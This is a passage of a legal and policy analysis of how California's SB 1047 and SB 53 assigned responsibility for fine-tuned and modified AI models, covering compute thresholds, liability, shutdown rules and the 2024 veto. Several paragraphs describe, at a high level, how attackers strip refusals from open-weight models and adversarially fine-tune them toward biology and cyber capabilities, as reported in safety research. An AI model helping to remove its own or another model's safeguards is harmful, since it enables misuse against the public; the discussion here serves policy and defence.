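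The 3×10^25 test doesn't apply, because the original was not a covered model. The finished model could still qualify under the main test if both companies' training counted, a question the June text had already left open. The later wording strengthened the case for counting both, because it defined fine-tuning only for covered models and their derivatives. Under that definition, the second company was training a model rather than fine-tuning one. But staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the main test as covering a new model "initially trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which suggests a single original run.

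Even if the finished model was covered, it is unclear who its developer would have been. A developer had to perform the initial training with sufficient compute and cost, and neither company had done so alone. The model might therefore have had no developer to carry out the duties. This problem would not have arisen if the second company had added 2×10^26 operations, since its own run would have passed the main test under either reading. SB 53 later dealt with the problem by adding together the compute from both runs.

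### Reinforcement learning and "additional data"

The definition of fine-tuning fits training a model on new documents. In reinforcement learning, much of the training material is the model's own scored attempts at problems, so a company could argue that it had exposed the model to feedback on those attempts and not to "additional data".

If that argument had succeeded, the reinforcement learning would still have counted as a post-training modification, since that term covered changes "by any means". The resulting model would have been a derivative, because the list of derivatives included copies with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning" and set no limit on those modifications. A company could then have spent 10^26 operations on reinforcement learning, turned a fairly ordinary chatbot into a highly capable programmer, and left the original developer responsible for the result. This would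 have restored the first drafts' unlimited exemption for one of the most effective kinds of later training.

The argument is weak, though, because the problems, attempts and scores are all information that the original training did not include, and "data" is an ordinary word for such information. "Unrelated" also poorly describes a method that adjusts the same weights, often in addition to conventional fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is better read as a form of fine-tuning, subject to the 3×10^25 limit. SB 53 avoided this dispute by explicitly naming reinforcement learning.

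It would then be unclear which operations count toward the limit. A modifier that uses 2×10^25 operations to generate attempted answers and another 2×10^25 to adjust the weights would pass the threshold only if both count. The bill referred to the computing power used in fine-tuning and made no exception for generating answers. Since the model could not have learned without the attempts, 4×10^25 is the more natural total.

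### Several modifiers in a row

According to the August overview, when a model passed from one modifier to another, nobody would have obligations under the bill unless they did the entire threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. The definition of a developer supports this, because it covers a person who fine-tunes with more than the specified compute and cost. A company could therefore download a model that others had already fine-tuned heavily, fine-tune it a little more, and know that it had not become a developer.

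Suppose three unrelated companies in turn each add 1.5×10^25 operations to a covered model, at about $21 million apiece. Together they add 4.5×10^25, but none of them is a developer. Whether the original developer remains responsible depends on which fine-tuning counts toward the 3×10^25 limit in the definition of a derivative. If all fine-tuning since the original release counts, the third company's version exceeds the limit and is no longer a derivative, so no developer is responsible for it. If each company's work is counted separately, the version is still a derivative and the original developer remains responsible for it.

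Separate counting fits the sponsors' approach better. Modifiers don't have to reconstruct a model's history, and someone remains responsible for the model. But separate counting doesn't limit the total compute that different modifiers can add. If ten companies each added 2.9×10^25 operations, their combined 2.9×10^26 would exceed the original training compute of a model just over the 10^26 line, but only the original developer would have duties.

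An obvious way to exploit the rule would be to divide one large job among several companies. Calvin wrote that common law standards would prevent this, and Mowshowitz predicted that a court would see through the scheme. Neither mentioned the bill's definition of a "person", which addressed the problem more directly. It included any "group of persons acting in concert", so companies that agreed to split 6×10^25 operations three ways could count as a single developer.

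The text was less clear about one company fine-tuning a model in stages. A firm might add 2×10^25 operations in March and the same again in September. Adding the two amounts seems right, since both are the firm's own work on the same model, and the total would make it a developer. But the bill priced compute "at the start of fine-tuning", as though there were only one start. It did not specify whether the September work was a continuation or a new job, or which month's price to use.

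## The 2024 dispute over original developers' responsibility for changes made by others

SB 1047's thresholds were so high that almost nobody who modified a model would have had duties under the bill. The duties stayed with the original developer, and the most heated argument in the summer of 2024 was over whether it was fair to hold a company responsible for what others did to its model. Wiener continued to amend the bill during the dispute, so some of the critics' claims that were correct in early August no longer were by the end of the month.

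### What the original developer had to do about derivatives

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model's conduct, if the model acted with little human oversight and the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

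Under the enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the original developer's duties began before training, when it had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and explain how the tests dealt with post-training modifications. It also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to alter other models, or build a new one, in a dangerous way.

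Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It had to take reasonable care to put safeguards on the model and its derivatives, and to ensure that people could trace harmful actions to the model or derivative that took them. The developer could not release the model if there was still an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm.

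Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would take in the same position. AGORA's copy of the final text lists four factors for a court to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks.

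Some of these duties applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled, such as copies on its own servers. Others also covered copies that strangers had downloaded and changed.

| Original developer's duty | Derivatives covered |
|---|---|
| Protect against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Those the developer controlled |
| Be able to shut the model down | Those the developer controlled |
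| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Those the developer controlled |
| Test for the risk of critical harm | All |
| Take reasonable care over safeguards | All |
| Take reasonable care that harm can be traced to the model | All, as far as reasonably possible |
| Withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable | All |

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener pointed to the words "controlled by the developer" as evidence that he had listened to the open-source community. That wording did help, but a company that planned to publish its weights had more reason to worry about the provisions in the last four rows, which required it to think in advance about copies it would never see.

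The final text also excluded three kinds of harm:

1. harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere;
2. harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially add to the software's ability to cause it;
3. harm that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing the model or a derivative.

Only California's Attorney General could sue a developer for breaching these duties. A court could impose a fine if the breach caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A breach that injured one person could be enough, because the harm did not have to be a critical harm. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Training compute for the trillion-parameter model in the earlier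 example, which used 1.02×10^26 operations, would cost about $146 million at $2 per chip-hour, so its developer would face a fine of up to $14.6 million for a first violation and $43.7 million for a later one.

The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and the bill did not cap them. After an attack that killed many people, damages could far exceed the fine. A court could issue an injunction before anyone was harmed, for example to make a developer fix a dangerous flaw before distributing a model further, as the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explained.

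One clause voided any contract that shifted this liability from a developer to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. An original developer could still forbid dangerous modifications in its licence, but it could not make modifiers pay for the developer's own breaches of the bill.

### Did small modifiers have duties?

Participants in the debate often confused the question of whether a person who modifies a model has duties with the question of whether the original developer is liable for harm done with the modified version. One example is a letter of 2 August from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm often known as a16z. The firm pointed out that the definition of a covered model derivative had no minimum compute or cost for changes other than fine-tuning. It concluded that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law,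 including start-ups that rely on open models.

The firm was right about the definition, but its conclusion did not follow. The bill placed its safety duties on developers, and a start-up that added a chat window to a downloaded model was not a developer. Because the start-up's version counted as a derivative, the original developer remained responsible for it.

Andreessen Horowitz had a better case on cost, where it was answering Wiener's claim that the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Wiener (2024) made the claim in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter of 1 July to the firm and to Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. Elsewhere in the letter, he acknowledged that the bill also covered people who used huge amounts of compute for fine-tuning, and the published text at the time set no minimum cost for them.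 At the prices used earlier, 3×10^25 operations would have cost between $21 million and $43 million, so a company could have become a developer while spending well under $100 million.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) attributes the firm's claim about fine-tuning to a misreading of the word "developer". That criticism fits the firm's statements about derivatives much better than those about cost. Wiener dealt with the cost problem in August by adding a $10 million minimum.

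The firm also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. But it counted all the compute used to train them. The threshold counted only compute used to fine-tune a covered model, and no one had yet released a covered model, so the examples did not show that anyone was close to the threshold.

Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, argued in a letter of 6 August that start-ups could still suffer if large companies stopped publishing models. Engine (2024) wrote that open models spare start-ups the most expensive part of development and let them concentrate on fine-tuning. Wiener's reassurance that people who tinkered with open weights had no duties did not address this concern, which was about whether the original developers would keep publishing their models.

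*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had almost the opposite complaint and thought the bill treated derivatives too gently. The group thought the largest models would become even more dominant if building on an existing model was easier than training a new one.

### The shutdown dispute

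SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model. Critics called this a kill switch. It alarmed open-source developers more than almost anything else in the bill, because they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

The wording changed several times. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, a newsletter analysis, describes the original version as incompatible with open models. By 5 June the definition covered copies in the custody, control or possession of the original developer or of a company operating a computing cluster, with an exception for models released under standard, non-negotiated licences. The California Chamber of Commerce found the exception hard to interpret and insufficient.

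The Assembly committee tried to simplify the definition on 20 June. Its new wording covered the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee's staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", because developers would have to shut down only models they controlled. On 1 July Wiener wrote that the amendment had made this "crystal clear".

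But the amendment had made it less clear, because only the item on derivatives mentioned control. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the requirement therefore applied to every covered model, regardless of who had it. However, the bill defined an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy fell under the item that required control. A reader had to combine two definitions to work that out, and a company deciding whether to publish its weights might not have wanted to rely on that interpretation.

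Two prominent critics wrote while the bill contained this wording. Fei-Fei Li (2024), a Stanford computer scientist, warned in the Fortune opinion piece *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* on 6 August that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared that someone might delete it. A day later Zoe Lofgren, a Californian and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a similar point in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that no entrepreneur would want to build a product on a system that its developer could switch off at any time.

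Brookings judged that the bill's wording was ambiguous enough that Li had not clearly misrepresented it, which seems fair. The claim about open models became wrong in August, when amendments added "controlled by a developer" to the item on covered models. The point about hosted models remained valid, because a start-up that rents access to a model on the developer's servers could lose it in a shutdown. Such companies already run that risk, since a developer can withdraw a model for its own reasons.

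### Liability for other people's misuse

Li's other main objection was that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold both that person and the original developer liable. Li thought this unfair because no developer can predict every use of its model. Lofgren expected companies to respond by no longer releasing open models, and cited Meta's decision not to release its new multimodal models in Europe as an example of regulation affecting releases. But Meta was reacting to European regulation, so its decision is only weak evidence of how companies would respond to this rule.

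Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, who thought open-source developers would take on "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training" of their models. The AI Alliance, an industry group backed by Meta and IBM, also opposed SB 1047, according to Transformer's newsletter report *Wiener*.

Under the bill, an original developer would have been liable for misuse only if it had breached one of its duties. Wiener explained in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that he had considered and rejected automatic liability for damage. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected in his open letter *Dear Fei-Fei* that Li's account of liability did not match his understanding of the bill. It was reasonable to describe the responsibility as "indefinite", since the bill set no date after which a developer's responsibility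 for derivatives ended. The phrase "any adversarial re-training" overstated the responsibility, because a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have been in breach.

Even so, the critics' objection was stronger in early August than it was later. Until June, the bill had counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly committee removed this test because it could have excused too much. Its staff gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, whose developer could argue that it might just as easily have picked up a knife. The replacement covered harms "caused or enabled" by a model, except those that came from publicly accessible information, and "enabled" can mean almost any contribution.

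The August amendments changed this to "materially enabled" and added the exclusion for harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled. In the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who turns a safe model into a highly dangerous one. The developer would not be liable if its model did not help and the bad actor could have built something just as dangerous from scratch. Li, Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz had all written roughly two weeks before these changes.

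Wiener also overstated his case. On 1 July he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer failed to take precautions and a catastrophe followed. The bill did not limit fines to cases of harm or imminent risk until August, and even the final text did not require a catastrophe.

### Should the person who misuses the model be the only one to answer for it?

In comments that the Assembly committee quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm. The law works this way for most crimes. The blog Astral Codex Ten applied the idea to the kind of attack the bill was written to prevent. If Meta trains a model and al-Qaeda fine-tunes it for terrorism, a rule that applies only to the fine-tuner works only if al-Qaeda complies with California regulations. The original developer may be the only party that could have prevented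 the attack and would obey the law.

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which support open AI development, took a more moderate position in a letter of 8 August. They accepted that developers share responsibility for safety, but wanted the law to divide it according to what each party can do. They compared an AI model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They particularly objected to the requirement for tests that would give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives.

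The comparison works for most uses of a language model. A kidnapper can write a note without a word processor, so the software hardly matters to the crime. The comparison works less well for a model that can guide an amateur through building a biological weapon, because the amateur might have failed without the model. Calvin gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers in a way that lets someone make and release a bioweapon, which would have counted as a critical harm.

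The argument for dividing responsibility by ability also supports part of SB 1047's approach. Only the original developer can test a model before release or decide to keep its weights private, but after release only the people who hold copies can control what happens to those copies. A law that divided responsibility this way would give the original developer strict duties before release and very few afterwards, which is close to what the final version of the bill did.

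The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Brookings thought this would probably mean less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty, since courts have applied that standard for hundreds of years. After the bill passed, Mozilla (2024) still asked Newsom to consider the serious harm the bill might do to the open-source ecosystem.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent teacher of AI, worried about how a jury would judge a developer years later. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, written before the August amendments, he imagined a developer that releases a model with safeguards it sincerely believes are reasonable. Opinions about AI then change, and a prosecutor persuades a jury that the safeguards were never reasonable. The four considerations in the final text would have reduced this risk, because a developer could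 show that it had followed a good protocol and done as much as its competitors. They would not have removed it, because jurors who have just heard about a massacre may find it hard to judge the release by what people knew at the time.

Ng also quoted the duty to prevent "unsafe post-training modifications" of a model and its derivatives, and complained that even leading researchers disagree about how to do this. But he left out the words "controlled by the developer", which came immediately after "all covered model derivatives" in the committee's text. Those words limited the duty mostly to keeping the developer's own copies secure. Other provisions contained the broader duties to test for dangerous changes and provide safeguards, and his complaint about scientific uncertainty was fair for those.

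### An attack with an altered model

Wiener mainly argued that developers could already be sued. California law requires everyone to take reasonable care to avoid injuring others, and he said SB 1047 only clarified what this meant for the largest models. A hypothetical case helps show how far this is true. The original developer publishes the weights of its trillion-parameter model, and a stranger downloads a copy, alters it to stop it refusing dangerous requests, and uses its advice to make a chemical weapon that kills many people.

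In an ordinary negligence case, the victims' families would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. They would also have to show that this general kind of harm was foreseeable, but not that the developer could have predicted this particular attack. Any large developer knows that people remove safeguards from open models. It is harder to know whether the altered model would be much use to someone making a weapon, and a careful developer would try to find out before release.

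The families would also have to prove causation. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that judges often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for" cause, meaning the harm would not have happened without it. California courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which in most cases includes the but-for test. If the stranger could have gotten the same help from a textbook or another model, the claim would probably fail.

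The developer would then argue that the stranger's crime broke the chain of causation. Lawyers call such an event a superseding cause. Courts are often reluctant to make one person pay for another's deliberate crime, but they are less reluctant when the crime is exactly the danger that made the first person's conduct careless. A company that leaves explosives in an unlocked shed cannot easily excuse itself by blaming the thief. In the same way, a developer whose own tests showed that an altered version could help make chemical weapons would struggle to blame the stranger. (New York's 2025 bill dealt with intervening actors in a separate clause.)

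Under the final version of SB 1047, the outcome would have depended on much the same facts.

| | The model's help was decisive | The attacker could have managed without it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested altered versions carefully and found no serious risk | Probably no breach, so no fine | No breach, so no fine |
| The developer skipped tests that similar companies ran | Fine and damages likely | Breach, but no fine for the attack; an injunction is possible |

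Even in the bottom-left case, the Attorney General would have had to show that the breach caused the deaths. If the omitted tests would have found nothing, skipping them did not cause the attack.

A drafting error seemed to leave cheap fine-tunes out of the definition of a derivative, but the original developer might still have been responsible for a stranger's version. The bill also covered harms that the original covered model materially enabled, and the altered copy would not have existed without that model. The same reasoning applies to a modifier that used enough compute to create a new covered model. Responsibility was supposed to switch to the modifier at that point, but no clause expressly relieved the original developer of its own pre-release duties.

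Wiener was right that the central questions were familiar. But his claim that the liability in SB 1047 was "profoundly smaller" than what developers already faced was misleading. The bill stated that its duties were in addition to those under other laws, so it could only increase a developer's total exposure. Andreessen Horowitz was right that fines, injunctions and mandatory testing were new.

The firm was less convincing when it argued that existing liability is limited because software developers usually have contracts with their users. The rule it cited restricts negligence claims for purely financial losses, so it would not stop the family of someone killed in an attack from suing. The family would also have no contract with the developer.

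Brookings sensibly concluded that SB 1047 would have made open models harder to release if a jury might consider it careless to publish a model with dangerous abilities. But a jury might also find this careless under ordinary negligence law, and to that extent the bill would have changed little.

### Can developers foresee and prevent dangerous changes?

If nobody can tell in advance what an altered model will be able to do, it is unfair to require developers to test for it. If developers can find out but cannot prevent the alteration, requiring the tests may in effect require them to keep some models private. In 2024 there was little good evidence either way. Brookings reported that a determined person could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Refusals are therefore a weak defence once a model's weights are public, but this finding does not establish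 how much harm the altered model could do, which also depends on the information it learned in training.

OpenAI studied that question before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues acted as a well-equipped attacker would and trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and cyberattacks. In both areas, the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. It was only slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI used the results in deciding to release the model.

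This is close to the testing that SB 1047 would have required, and it suggests that Li's objection was too strong. A developer does not have to predict every use if it can measure the most dangerous version it knows how to make. But the study covered only two areas and compared gpt-oss with the models of mid-2025. Someone may later find a better way to train the same weights, and the developer could not withdraw them by then.

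It is hard to prevent others from making a model dangerous through further training. Defences that developers added after the original training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, so that the model would never learn it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

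That is a big improvement, but it covers only a small part of what SB 1047 asked original developers to consider. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on 300 million tokens would take about 1.8×10^21 operations:

6 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^8) = 1.8 × 10^21

The bill's fine-tuning limit, 3×10^25 operations, is nearly 17,000 times higher. Nobody knows whether filtering would withstand that much training or work as well in a model more than a hundred times larger. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. SB 1047 counted access to tools as a post-training modification, so a developer that relied on filtering would still have had to test for this.

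The evidence since 2024 therefore supports Wiener's view that developers can learn a good deal about what an altered model might do, but also the critics' view that developers have no dependable way to stop someone from altering it. If tests show serious danger, reasonable care may require the developer not to publish the weights. Supporters of the bill did not always make this clear. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the sponsors' campaign, said that developers could release any covered model openly after safety testing, provided they could reasonably reach the necessary conclusion about its risks. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* was more direct in agreeing with the critics that the bill could discourage companies from releasing large open-weight models, though it found that some of the criticism concerned provisions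 Wiener had already removed.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the bill would have let the state hold developers liable for harm from models "they directly control", but that limit applied only to the bill's shutdown requirement. A developer could also have been liable for harm done with a copy that a stranger had altered, which many of the letters had been about.

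In his veto message, Newsom did not mention derivatives, fine-tuning, open models or liability for other people's changes. He objected that the bill targeted only the largest models and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols, and wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" to be clear and enforceable.

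One supporter of the bill, quoted anonymously by Astral Codex Ten, thought Newsom might have meant that the state should regulate applications rather than models. A company that fine-tuned a model for legal work would then bear most of the responsibility for the modified model. That would have favoured the critics of original developer liability, but this interpretation goes well beyond what the message says. Some of the smaller, specialised models that worried Newsom would be modified versions of larger ones, but he did not suggest who should be responsible for them.

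## SB 53 in 2025: adding fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total

SB 53, which Wiener introduced after the veto of SB 1047, counts a model's original training and its later training toward a single threshold of 10^26 operations. It has no category for derivative models and no separate threshold for fine-tuning. This works well when a company keeps training its own model but less well when it modifies another company's, because a person becomes a regulated developer only by using enough compute. The wording leaves room to argue about whether a modifier has "used" the compute that went into the original model.

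### What the governor's experts recommended

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to study how California should regulate the most advanced models. Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group advised lawmakers not to rely on training compute alone. Training compute doesn't show how widely people will use a model, and better algorithms can soon make a threshold out of date. Distillation and synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) also make compute harder to count. The experts thought that if lawmakers used compute at all, it would work best as an easy-to-apply first filter.

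They wrote in a footnote that lawmakers might want one set of obligations for the original developer and another for "an entity downstream that modifies the model". They considered the treatment of derivative models essential to proportionate regulation, but did not suggest where to draw the line.

The group also cautioned against using ordinary measures of company size, such as the number of employees, because small companies like DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. The final version of SB 53 applies a compute threshold to all developers and adds a revenue threshold for the heavier duties.

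### How the count entered the bill

The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 regulated "large developers", defined as anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The text did not specify whether later training counted toward this threshold.

The counting rule first appears in amendments reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The amendments required the total to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications to a preceding foundation model". They also limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Committee staff discussed the revenue test when explaining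 the changes to the bill's scope, but did not discuss the counting rule.

This version created a problem for modifiers because it applied the running total directly to the person. A company that fine-tuned someone else's 10^26-operation model could seem to have "trained" a model with more than 10^26 operations, however little computation it had added. The revenue test would have excluded a small start-up, but not a bank or a hospital chain.

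On 5 September Wiener rewrote the definitions to define the model and the developer separately. A frontier model was now a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer was a person who trains such a model and meets a compute test for it. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including that of their affiliates, were large frontier developers. The drafters also added the words "the developer applies" to the counting rule's reference to modifications.

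A second committee analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (11 September 2025), describes a frontier developer as someone who "has access to the level of compute required". This is a loose paraphrase, since a company can have access to an enormous data centre without using it to train a model, but it suggests that the staff had in mind companies with very large computing resources of their own.

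The analysis also quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which complained that the bill ignored the companies that routinely fine-tune other people's models. The groups wanted the bill to state that a frontier developer's obligations did not extend to models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. The legislature did not add this clause. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the Senate's final vote on 13 September as 29 to 8.

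### The running total

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model in two steps. Section 22757.11(i)(1) sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. Paragraph (i)(2) provides that the total "shall include" computing for the original training run. It also includes any later reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, along with "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". As a sum:

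total = original training + fine-tuning + reinforcement learning + other material modifications

Under SB 53, the preceding model only has to be a foundation model, so a model of any size can become a frontier model if later training brings its total compute above the threshold. This removes most of the doubt that SB 1047 left about models starting just below its threshold. SB 53 also explicitly includes reinforcement learning, which settles whether it counts or must first qualify as exposure to "additional data". SB 53 has no cost test like SB 1047's $100 million and $10 million minimums, so falling chip prices do not affect which models are covered.

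In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the large pre-training run. They acknowledged that later training could make a model much more capable, but thought it impractical to measure the total again after every round of fine-tuning. Remeasuring is unnecessary, however, for a model whose original run took 2×10^26 operations, because it is already over the threshold, or for one whose run took 10^24, because ordinary fine-tuning will not bring it close. Only developers between those extremes need to keep a careful tally, and they are the ones who could otherwise avoid the law by moving work from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

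The words "the developer applies" probably protect original developers from having other people's training counted toward their models' totals. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 9×10^25 operations, and a stranger downloads a copy and trains it with another 2×10^25. The stranger's version has a total of 1.1×10^26 operations, but the company's model stays at 9×10^25 because the company did not apply the extra training.

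The phrase is less helpful when several companies work on a model in turn. SB 53 does not define "developer" on its own, so if one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third fine-tunes it again, it is unclear which company the phrase refers to. If it refers only to the third, paragraph (i)(2) does not expressly include the second company's fine-tuning. But that fine-tuning is part of the finished model's training, and the main test in (i)(1) concerns all the computing power used to train the model. The list after "shall include" is also only a minimum, so the better view is that the total includes computing power from every stage.

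### Whose compute makes someone a frontier developer?

Section 22757.11(h) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power for that model to meet the specifications in subdivision (i).

The compute test is simple for a company that trains its own model from start to finish, but there are two ways to apply it to a company that modifies an existing model. *B* is the compute used to train the base model, and *M* is the compute the modifier adds.

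- On the own-compute reading, the modifier is a frontier developer only if *M* is greater than 10^26.
- On the inherited-compute reading, the modifier is a frontier developer if *B* + *M* is greater than 10^26.

*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written as the bill neared its final votes, says the threshold counts only compute used by "that person (not someone else)" and concludes that people who fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations. A reader quoted the counting rule in reply and asked why a fine-tuner's total would not include the original training run.

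The developer definition refers to the specifications in subdivision (i), which also contains the rule that the original training run counts. If that rule is part of the specifications, a company that modifies a model could start with the base model's total and add its own work. But the definition covers computing power that the developer "used". A start-up that downloads a finished model uses the model, but it would be odd to say it used the tens of millions of chip-hours that another company used to train it.

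### Five cases

The table applies both readings to five cases. The last two columns concern whoever did the latest training.

| Case | Total for the finished model | Frontier model? | Frontier developer on own compute? | Frontier developer on inherited compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab uses 8×10^25 for original training and 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning | 1.1×10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
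| A start-up adds 10^24 to another firm's model of 2×10^26 | 2.01×10^26 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A firm adds 7×10^25 to another firm's model of 5×10^25 | 1.2×10^26 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A firm adds 1.1×10^26 to another firm's model | More than 1.1×10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A lab makes three products from its own base of 9×10^25 | 9.5×10^25, 9.5×10^25 and 1.1×10^26 | Only the largest | Yes | Yes |

The counting rule works best for a lab that adds reinforcement learning to its own model. Because the rule counts both stages, the model crosses the threshold two-thirds of the way through the reinforcement learning, and the lab can't argue that it trained the model with 8×10^25 operations and merely improved it afterwards. The lab may become a frontier developer much earlier, because the definition includes a person who has started training and "intends to use" enough compute. If the lab planned both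 stages from the beginning, it qualified on the first day of pre-training. If it decided on the reinforcement learning only after seeing the base model, it probably qualified when it made that decision and began the work.

The start-up's version is a frontier model on either reading, because the base model was already at twice the threshold. The start-up spent about $1.4 million at the $2 chip price used earlier. It is not a frontier developer on the own-compute reading, because its training reached only 1 percent of the threshold. The inherited-compute reading makes it a frontier developer, along with anybody who fine-tunes the same model on a single rented machine. The start-up with the chemistry papers, which spent about $86,000, would also have become a frontier developer on that reading with its first training step, because the base model alone had used 1.02×10^26 operations.

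When a firm adds 7×10^25 operations to a model trained with 5×10^25, the finished model almost certainly counts as a frontier model, at 1.2×10^26. The original developer never trained a frontier model. The modifier did, but it used only 7×10^25 operations of its own, which would cost about $100 million. On the own-compute reading, neither company is a frontier developer, even though the finished model is a frontier model.

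If each company stays just below 10^26 operations, two of them can produce a model trained with nearly 2×10^26, and three can produce one trained with nearly 3×10^26. The definition of a large frontier developer adds affiliates' revenue together, but no clause does the same for their compute. Two subsidiaries of one company might therefore try to divide a training run between them. A court could still conclude that the parent "initiated the training" and intended to use the full amount. That conclusion would be harder to reach for two unrelated companies, one of which downloaded the other's model.

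*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes treating companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so that they cannot avoid a threshold by passing a half-trained open-weight model from one to another. SB 1047 had a similar safeguard in its definition of "person", which included groups acting in concert. SB 53's definitions have no equivalent.

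The firm that adds 1.1×10^26 operations is a frontier developer on either reading, whatever the size of the base model. At the same chip price, it spends about $157 million. Under SB 1047, it would have become a developer at 3×10^25 operations, or about $43 million, if the base was a covered model. On the own-compute reading of SB 53, a modifier can therefore do more than three times as much training before it takes on a developer's duties. Such a firm could add 9×10^25 operations to the most capable open-weight model without becoming a frontier developer.

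The lab with three products raises a different problem, because it builds several models from one base. Suppose training the base took 9×10^25 operations. The lab then fine-tunes it into a general assistant and a translation model, using 5×10^24 operations for each, and into a coding model, using 2×10^25. The coding model's total is 1.1×10^26, which exceeds the 10^26 threshold and makes the lab a frontier developer. The other two models total 9.5×10^25 each, which is below the threshold.

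Each product's total should include all the operations used on the base plus those used on its own branch, because the operations that went into the coding model did not train the assistant. A very literal reading might add all three together, for a sum of 1.2×10^26, since the rule includes "any" later fine-tuning that the developer applies to a preceding model, and the lab applied all of it to the same base. If each branch is counted separately and the lab had used only 5×10^24 operations on the coding model as well, it would have used 1.05×10^26 in all without producing a frontier model.

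Casper and colleagues note that closely related models often behave alike, and that testing each one separately may be wasteful. They suggest that lawmakers might regulate developers or families of models instead. SB 53 does this only in part. It applies to developers, but a developer qualifies only if at least one of its models exceeds the compute threshold by itself.

### Which reading fits the law better

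The strongest evidence for the own-compute reading is in section 22757.14. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition of a frontier developer so that it covers those frontier-model developers "who are themselves at the frontier" of AI development. The phrase would be pointless unless some people, such as the start-up that added 10^24 operations, could work on a frontier model without being the kind of company the law is meant for.

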